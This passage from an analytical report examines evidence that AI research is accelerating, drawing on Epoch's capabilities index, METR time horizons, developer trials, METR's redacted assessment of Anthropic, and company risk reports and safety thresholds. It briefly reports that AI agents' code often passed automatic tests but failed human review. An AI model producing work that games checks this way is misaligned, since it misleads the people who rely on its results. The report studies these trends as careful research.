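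People disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". If so, automated researchers that only improve network designs would be working on the smaller source of progress. Gundlach and colleagues found estimates of up to a threefold gain from better data selection, but considered them too uncertain to include in their total. Some gains also happen only once, since a company that has removed the junk from its internet text can't get the same benefit again. Practice problems with automatic checks are more promising, because AI systems could help produce them in large numbers.

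### Time and the physical world

Some work takes time no matter how many researchers a company has, and Jones's equation does not include this limit. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many brilliant AI researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

The main training run is the longest delay in the loop. A company that trains four models a year, one after another, can fit ten years of progress into one only if each model brings two and a half years' worth. Better algorithms can shorten the runs, but a company that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to improve the model. If training becomes three times as efficient, the company can train a better model in three months or an equally good one in one month.

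Outside computing, researchers also need laboratories, materials and people to handle them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) represents research in general as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, with an exponent of 0.7 on thinking. If thinking grows 1,000-fold and the physical inputs stay fixed, research effort rises by

$$1{,}000^{0.7} \approx 126$$

The exponent comes from the share of American research spending that goes to labour. This is a loose guide because some of that labour is physical. The formula also assumes a σ of 1, and the gain would be far smaller if thinking is a poor substitute for laboratory work.

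### Acceleration in easily checked work

The loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow abilities probably include programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check. Managing a hospital or judging a novel's quality would depend on broad abilities.

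Algorithmic efficiency can improve faster and faster without broad ability doing the same. Suppose efficiency doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3. If each doubling adds 8 points to some measure of broad ability, that ability accelerates too. But if training data for broad skills are running out, the first doubling might add 8 points, the second 4 and the third 2. Broad ability would then rise by a steady two thirds of a point a month.

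Such an acceleration could lead to solutions to famous problems in mathematics while most office work changed at its usual pace. Cunningham and colleagues mention that narrow progress could become broad if, for example, agents trying only to raise a benchmark score discovered a method that lets models learn from a few examples and keep learning after release. They still consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term.

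### A growth spurt

Even narrow progress may not last if AI can improve only part of what makes a model efficient. Suppose that training depends on two processes and AI can speed up only one of them. If the compute costs of the processes add up, overall efficiency *A* is given by

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

where the two terms on the right are the costs of the processes. If they start out equal and AI makes one process 12 times as efficient, overall efficiency rises 1.85-fold, just as in Amdahl's law. Further gains in the same process can never bring the total to 2. Progress surges while AI removes the cost it can reduce, and stalls when nearly all of the remaining cost lies in the other process.

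Some processes also have limited room for improvement. If the programs that run calculations on the chips already achieve 50% of the maximum speed, no researcher can make them more than twice as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues report a small experiment by METR that fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after the first few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on a problem that many people had already worked on, so they are weak evidence about research in general or about better agents.

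A growth spurt could still be very large. Forethought's simulation assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient before it reached its limits. This range has not been measured. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so gains of that size would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

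## Has AI progress sped up?

The best AI systems have improved about twice as fast since 2024 as they did before, according to the two main public measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has since risen at a steady rate, which suggests that progress sped up once rather than continuing to accelerate. METR's time horizon can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because its tasks are nearly too easy to measure the latest models.

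### A break in the index

To find out whether the pace had changed, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet to their scores, trying 5,000 possible meeting dates and choosing the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch calls this a 90% acceleration, though the exact figure is 85%.

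Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used two standard statistical tests that penalise the extra flexibility, and both favoured two lines. The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch's 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the break could have come at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Early models also took few of the benchmark tests, so their scores are imprecise. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, so this analysis cannot rule out a gradual acceleration.

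Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests, separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all other models predicted best. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and developers train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. These models started at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. But on each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well.

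Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record among reasoning models had risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first came out in September 2024. A simple check of the scores shows almost no further acceleration within that period. The record rose by 13.4 points, or 14.8 a year, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 12.5 points, or 14.9 a year, from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

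### Time horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons with a larger set of tasks. The table shows how long the horizon took to double, depending on the first year included.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

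Growth has been faster in recent years with either set of tasks. But the new set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, so the choice of tasks also matters. GPT-4's measured horizon fell by 35% and GPT-5's rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. The figure for 2019 stayed the same partly because METR reused the oldest models' values instead of retesting them.

METR's correction of March 2026 hardly affects the trend. The largest cut, 20%, is equal to about a third of one doubling, and at the January rate the horizon doubled almost eight times between the start of 2024 and late 2025.

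The larger problem is a shortage of hard tasks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. Once a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, its 50% horizon lies beyond them, and METR has to extrapolate.

Small differences in success rates then lead to very different horizons. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, which implies that β, the steepness of the success curve, is about 0.5. With that value, a model that succeeds at 60% of 16-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of 36 hours, and one that succeeds at 70% has a 50% horizon of 87 hours. If there were 30 such tasks, 21 successes instead of 18 would more than double the horizon.

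This is why METR added its 16-hour warning to its tracking page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May 2026, when it also added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR had added no later model by August, so the chart cannot show whether progress has sped up since.

Gary Marcus and others have criticised the time horizon more generally. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that its design is too weak for a measure that so many people treat as a bellwether. METR lists several weaknesses. It averages completion times from only the successful human attempts, and the people it hires know less about a project than the project's regular staff would. The tasks are also tidier than real work, and agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

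Some of these problems affect the level of the horizon but not its growth. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be twice as long and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length are more serious. If METR overestimated human times mainly for the longest tasks, recent models would look too good and progress would look too fast. This is hard to rule out because those tasks lack timed human attempts.

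### Straight lines on different scales

Steady progress in ECI points can look like a slowdown on an individual benchmark. Under the ECI's formula, when ECI scores rise linearly, models' odds of success on any given benchmark grow exponentially. On a benchmark with an α of about 0.1, a gain of 14 points a year would quadruple the odds every year, and the score would change as follows.

| Year | ECI minus the benchmark's difficulty | Odds of success | Score |
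|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −14 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 14 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 28 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 4 | 42 | 64 to 1 | 98% |

The score rises by 30 points in each of the first two years, then by 14 and then by 4, although the ECI rises by the same amount every year. Looking only at this benchmark would make it seem that progress had nearly stopped. Any score that cannot exceed 100% has to slow down eventually. Epoch avoids this problem by adding harder benchmarks to the index, but the trend then depends partly on which benchmarks it adds.

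A sudden change of pace, such as a doubling, shows up equally on every scale that converts smoothly into the first, because the conversion is the same just before and just after the change. A gradual acceleration may not show up on every scale, since a curve that bends upwards on one can be straight on another. A sharp break in 2024 would therefore be better evidence of faster progress than a gentle curve, but 17 imprecise points are not enough to be sure that the break was sharp.

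### One step or a rising rate?

A single step up raises the rate of progress once, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would keep raising it. Suppose the ECI is at 150 and rising by 14 points a year. If that rate stays constant, the index reaches 164 after one year and 178 after two. If the rate itself grows by 40% a year, the index reaches about 167 after one year and 190 after two.

Models' scores vary enough around the trend to hide the difference in the first year but not in the second. Epoch AI's straight line predicts that the next record model will score 165 in early September 2026 (90% interval 162 to 171) or 170 at the end of December (166 to 176). A single score above the interval could be chance, but several in a row from more than one company would be good evidence that the rate had risen again.

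One company can also speed up while the overall record does not. In Epoch's data, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year over the next eight months, up to Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 15.5 points higher than Sonnet 4.5, but three of those points only closed Anthropic's gap with GPT-5. Without them, Anthropic's rate would have been about 18 points a year, still faster than before.

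The best evidence for a continuing acceleration also comes from Anthropic. METR's November assessment estimated that the company's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. He argues that its unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster pace. Outsiders can't check this for other companies, whose unreleased models aren't in the public data.

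### Explanations other than compounding

Reasoning models are the most obvious explanation for the change in 2024, but the first ones came out in September, five months after the break that Epoch estimated. Epoch's method may account for some of this gap, because it fits two lines that have to meet. Reasoning models began with a jump in ability, and such lines can only approximate a jump if the steeper one starts too early.

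However, non-reasoning models also sped up. Their record score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to an updated GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points, or about 11 a year, until GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch's average of 6 points a year for these models covers both periods. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other companies needed a year to match it. In that case, the year before the break was unusually slow, which makes the acceleration since then look larger than it was.

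Reinforcement learning could also have produced a temporary surge in progress. While it accounts for 1% of the computation used to train a model, a developer can increase it tenfold by adding 9% to the total. Once it accounts for half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. The post *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

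The ECI showed no such slowdown up to June 2026, although this cheap growth may already have been ending. Epoch AI roughly estimated that for o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for the main training stage. A slide xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 three months later implied that the two stages used about the same amount of compute for that model.

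Faster spending on training is a weaker explanation. Training compute was already growing quickly long before 2024, and steady growth cannot by itself explain a change of pace. A single company can still get ahead of the trend with an unusually large training run. In spring 2026 Todd thought such a run and a fluke were the two most plausible explanations for Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. METR has since said it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

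Companies may also have become better at training for the kinds of problems that benchmarks contain. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist largely of easily checked work in programming and mathematics. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to write a working machine-learning program without tools. Developers have not trained models much for those conditions. This suggests that the acceleration was narrower than the ECI implies, but Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

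METR's results for Anthropic raise the same question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

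High scores can overstate how useful a model is. METR's *Notes* reports a study of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests. But the gap between scores and usefulness would have to be growing to make progress appear to speed up when it hadn't, and the study does not show whether it is growing because it covers only recent agents.

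### Discoveries outside the benchmarks

If AI has become much more capable, people should be discovering more with it. METR's August 2026 note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* looks for evidence of this in public records. It finds a sharp acceleration in computer security, a probable one in mathematics and no clear one in algorithms. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

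In security, METR counted newly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. The last column below compares each count, scaled to a full year, with 2025.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 to date | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
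| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Disclosures of serious software flaws have risen too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos in April. AI was credited with finding at least 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL and 1.3% of Microsoft's, although not everyone who uses AI reports it. Some of the increase may also come from people spending more to find flaws. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used has grown much more slowly, but reports of attacks can lag discoveries by months or years.

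Mathematicians are writing more papers. They posted 743 in combinatorics in July 2026, about twice the monthly average for 2025. It is harder to tell how much more they are discovering. METR checked several long-standing lists of open problems and found that AI had helped resolve three of the entries in 2026. A mathematician working with Claude Fable found a counterexample to one of them, the Jacobian conjecture. Three results in a year are too few to establish a trend. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in the number of figures, tables or theorems per academic paper, and no fall in errors in mathematical theorems since 2022.

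Progress in algorithms matters most to whether AI progress compounds. METR followed seven long-running efforts to improve an algorithm, and none had clearly accelerated. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013 and showed no sign of speeding up in 2026. In a contest to train a small image-recognition model as quickly as possible, an AI system cut the record time by about 23%, but past improvements in the contest make that unexceptional.

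METR finds this puzzling, because researchers reported in January 2026 that a simple AI system had beaten the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried. Improvements to these older algorithms may have become harder to find, or people may have spent less on applying AI to them than to security. The most relevant discoveries may also be secret, because AI companies have good reason to keep cheaper training methods to themselves. The public record could therefore show no speed-up even if the companies' own research had sped up a great deal.

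AI companies' revenue is harder to inflate than a test score, and its growth has sped up. Todd calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But total revenue growth can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. Suppose one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company makes up a growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's rising share could explain much of the acceleration.

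## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI makes the company's models improve about 1.7 times as fast, though values from 1.2 to 2.1 would also fit. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. The two numbers differ so much mainly because the first describes how fast the models improve and the second how fast people complete their own tasks. Research output, such as code, experiments and papers, comes between the two.

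### What AI does for one person

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers supplied 246 tasks from large projects they had worked on for years, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

The slowdown finding is now out of date. It applied to the tools of early 2025 and to developers who knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured still matters, because most later evidence about individuals comes from their own reports.

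METR also had an AI agent try a few of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). Someone who receives code like that still has to spend time finding out what is wrong with it.

METR then ran a follow-up with newer tools. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that recent models probably do speed developers up, but that METR could not measure the effect reliably. One problem was selection, because a trial can only randomise tasks that developers are willing to do without AI, and they are least willing where AI helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for half of all tasks and saves nothing on the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if developers withhold every task in the first group, the trial will find no saving.

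The other problem was that developers had begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same two hours, recording two hours for each makes the work look three times as slow as it was.

Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's judgement. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI made them a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who builds a chart in one hour instead of three has worked three times as fast, but may have gained little if nobody needed the chart. Respondents also thought AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time that AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial, who believed it was speeding them up.

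Anthropic employees have reported much higher figures. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, those using the company's most capable internal model estimated their gain at about 12 times. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the results as very weak evidence.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how demanding even a smaller claim is if taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy without AI if each employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The author considered this very unlikely.

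METR had criticised Anthropic's use of surveys before. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey to argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### From faster people to faster progress

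Even if the twelvefold figure were correct, Anthropic's models would not improve 12 times as fast, because people who work faster still share the same chips, and part of each new model's improvement comes from using more training compute.

A rough calculation with figures from earlier in the report shows how much this matters. If researchers' pay is a third of the cost of developing a model and research effort responds to each input according to its share of costs, a twelvefold gain in productivity raises research effort by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3 times. Suppose algorithms then improve 2.3 times as fast. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, algorithms account for about 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in doublings. The overall pace becomes

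$$0.58 + 0.42 \times 12^{1/3} \approx 1.5$$

times what it was. The result depends heavily on the assumed cost share. If people accounted for half of research effort instead of a third, the same twelvefold gain would make progress about twice as fast. But any version that gives chips a substantial role will produce a number far below 12.

The calculation also makes METR's finding for Anthropic look surprising. With a cost share of a third, doubling the overall pace would require algorithms to improve about 3.4 times as fast and researchers to become almost 40 times as productive. METR's summary, reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, also says that a clear acceleration would be surprising, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

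### Code, experiments and papers

Anthropic has published the most figures on research output. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that nobody has audited these numbers and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

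The code figures could still imply a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to them and found that coding agents alone must have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A simple example shows both the argument and its weakness. If research output is the square root of code multiplied by everything else, eight times as much code makes a researcher

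$$\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$$

times as productive. If half of the new code is padding, there is only four times as much useful code, and the gain falls to 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and no second person had checked his mathematics, though Claude had.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure who is in charge of the work. The company announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge its own contribution. The 26% is also a share of the work, not a speed-up. If Claude did that share without taking up any human time and gave no help with the rest, people could get about 1.35 times as much done as before. Supervision takes time, which lowers this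 number, but AI also helps with work that people lead, which raises it.

AI has had mixed results on tests with a measurable outcome. Anthropic regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a large improvement, but the original code must have been slow to allow it. On NanoGPT, which programmers had already made very fast, the agents in METR's experiment soon stopped making progress. Frontier companies have also heavily optimised their main training code, so METR's result, though from a single run, may better indicate how much AI can speed that code up.

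Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on METR's evaluations of public models up to November. They conclude that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do specific research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set research priorities. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

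An agent that needs help can still be useful. If a six-hour task takes only 15 minutes of a researcher's time, the researcher saves almost the whole day. But the need for help limits how many agents a company can use, because one person giving that much help can keep at most 24 of them busy. Running a million agents would require tens of thousands of supervisors.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Ramez Naam used the same kind of internal data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate how quickly AI is learning to do research. He compared METR's time horizons with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Real tasks are messier than METR's, so shorter time horizons on them are not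 surprising. The slower growth is more important, but people may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam used little data from Anthropic because Anthropic has published less detail.

The experiment Salvaggio cited, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), tested agents on whole research projects. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering and produced results for both questions, but the original authors rejected both. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may judge other answers to their own question harshly. Still, the result is consistent with the finding at OpenAI that agents can do much of the labour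 but need a person to steer them.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Research output matters for compounding only if it leads to better models. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether it does. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. As *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so they relied on Anthropic's scores.

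Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR plotted each unreleased model at the date when most Anthropic employees could use it. Three of these models, which finished training between July and October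 2026, strongly affect the result.

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well. One choice is how to model task difficulty, which matters most when models are close to full marks. On a benchmark with an α of 0.1, the index's usual formula treats a rise from 96% to 98% as a gain of about 7 points, the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. If the last few questions are harder or easier than the formula assumes, the 7-point figure could be much too low or too high. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so many of its newest scores are in this range.

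The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Other companies' models can change the result for Anthropic because their scores affect how difficult each benchmark appears. A benchmark that looks hard based on Claude scores alone may look easier if other models do well on it.

METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months and saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail. Outside estimates of these bottlenecks deserve even less confidence, since METR had internal data and eleven weeks to investigate.

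### What the public cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&amp;D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states at the start that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot see Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of the possible bottlenecks, both of which outsiders would need to work out whether the feedback loop can sustain itself. METR also warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

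Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are credible, and the commercial one would apply even if the evidence were weak.

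Readers still have some grounds for trusting METR's judgement. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, and METR kept control of its conclusions. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they did not simply confirm what they already believed. But METR depends on companies for access, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could reduce that access in future. Bot Mutiny also reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities.

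### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

The best objection to METR's interpretation uses only public data. The blogger nostalgebraist later pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. AI agents were too weak at the time to be a plausible cause. Anthropic's public scores show no such change in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. Since each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic's speedup may have come mostly from adopting the same training method later, with only a small contribution from AI assistance.

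Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break in the company's trend. This timing counts against the objection but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic may not have used this kind of training on a large scale until later. METR partly agrees with the objection, since it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025.

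The two explanations are easier to tell apart by what happened after the speedup. A company that adopts a better training method once should continue at the new, higher rate, whereas the rate should keep rising if AI's help is growing. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further recently, but the public cannot examine that evidence.

Alternatively, a larger model may have caused a one-off jump. Earlier in the year, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Claude Mythos Preview did so well because it belonged to a new, bigger class of models. It also said that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the company's index.

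In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart from METR's assessment with a separate jump at Mythos. The data also fit well if progress after the jump was 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, Anthropic has still accelerated, but some of METR's figure of 1.9 comes from a single jump that may not happen again.

METR gave other reasons why its estimate might be too high. The AECI consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The estimate could also be too low, for example because growth in the AECI has sometimes understated how much models' real-world abilities have grown.

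Most of these objections are about the size and cause of the acceleration more than whether it happened. Anthropic's models improved noticeably faster than before in every analysis except the lowest of METR's alternatives, which leaves almost no acceleration to explain.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic had also been hiring, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

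The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If the pace has doubled, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1, so without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2). The table repeats this calculation for the values that would not have surprised METR.

| Current pace compared with the old one | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up from AI |
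|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

These figures include only the help AI has added since the earlier period. Claude was already helping some engineers before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with using no AI would be somewhat larger.

Any such percentage also depends partly on convention. Suppose hiring alone would have made progress 1.25 times as fast, AI alone would have made it 1.6 times as fast, and the two together doubled the pace. If the original pace is 1, removing AI would lower the pace by 0.75 and removing the new staff would lower it by 0.4. Those drops add up to 1.15, which is more than the total increase of 1. They overlap because the new staff also work with AI, so part of the increase depends on both causes, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide that part between them.

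So far, AI mostly speeds up AI research by helping human researchers. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early "signs of life". This speedup fits the broad definition of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, but not the strict one, which requires full automation.

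### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but it did not think the research was yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because models had come close to full marks on its best tests.

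METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it seemed plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Readers who saw only "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

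In September, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. This is consistent with METR's later figure of about 2, because "or more" sets no upper limit. METR's result also doesn't prove that the public statement in August was false, because Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the pace in October with the pace a year or more earlier. METR's central estimates imply that AI has sped up research about 1.7 times since that earlier period, which is less than 2. The August statement was misleading mainly because it left out how close to 2 the company thought it was.

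### When is the speed-up large enough to matter?

AI companies have set thresholds for automated research at which they are supposed to tighten their safety measures. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined two for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long to develop as it did in 2024, and that this pace continues for several months.

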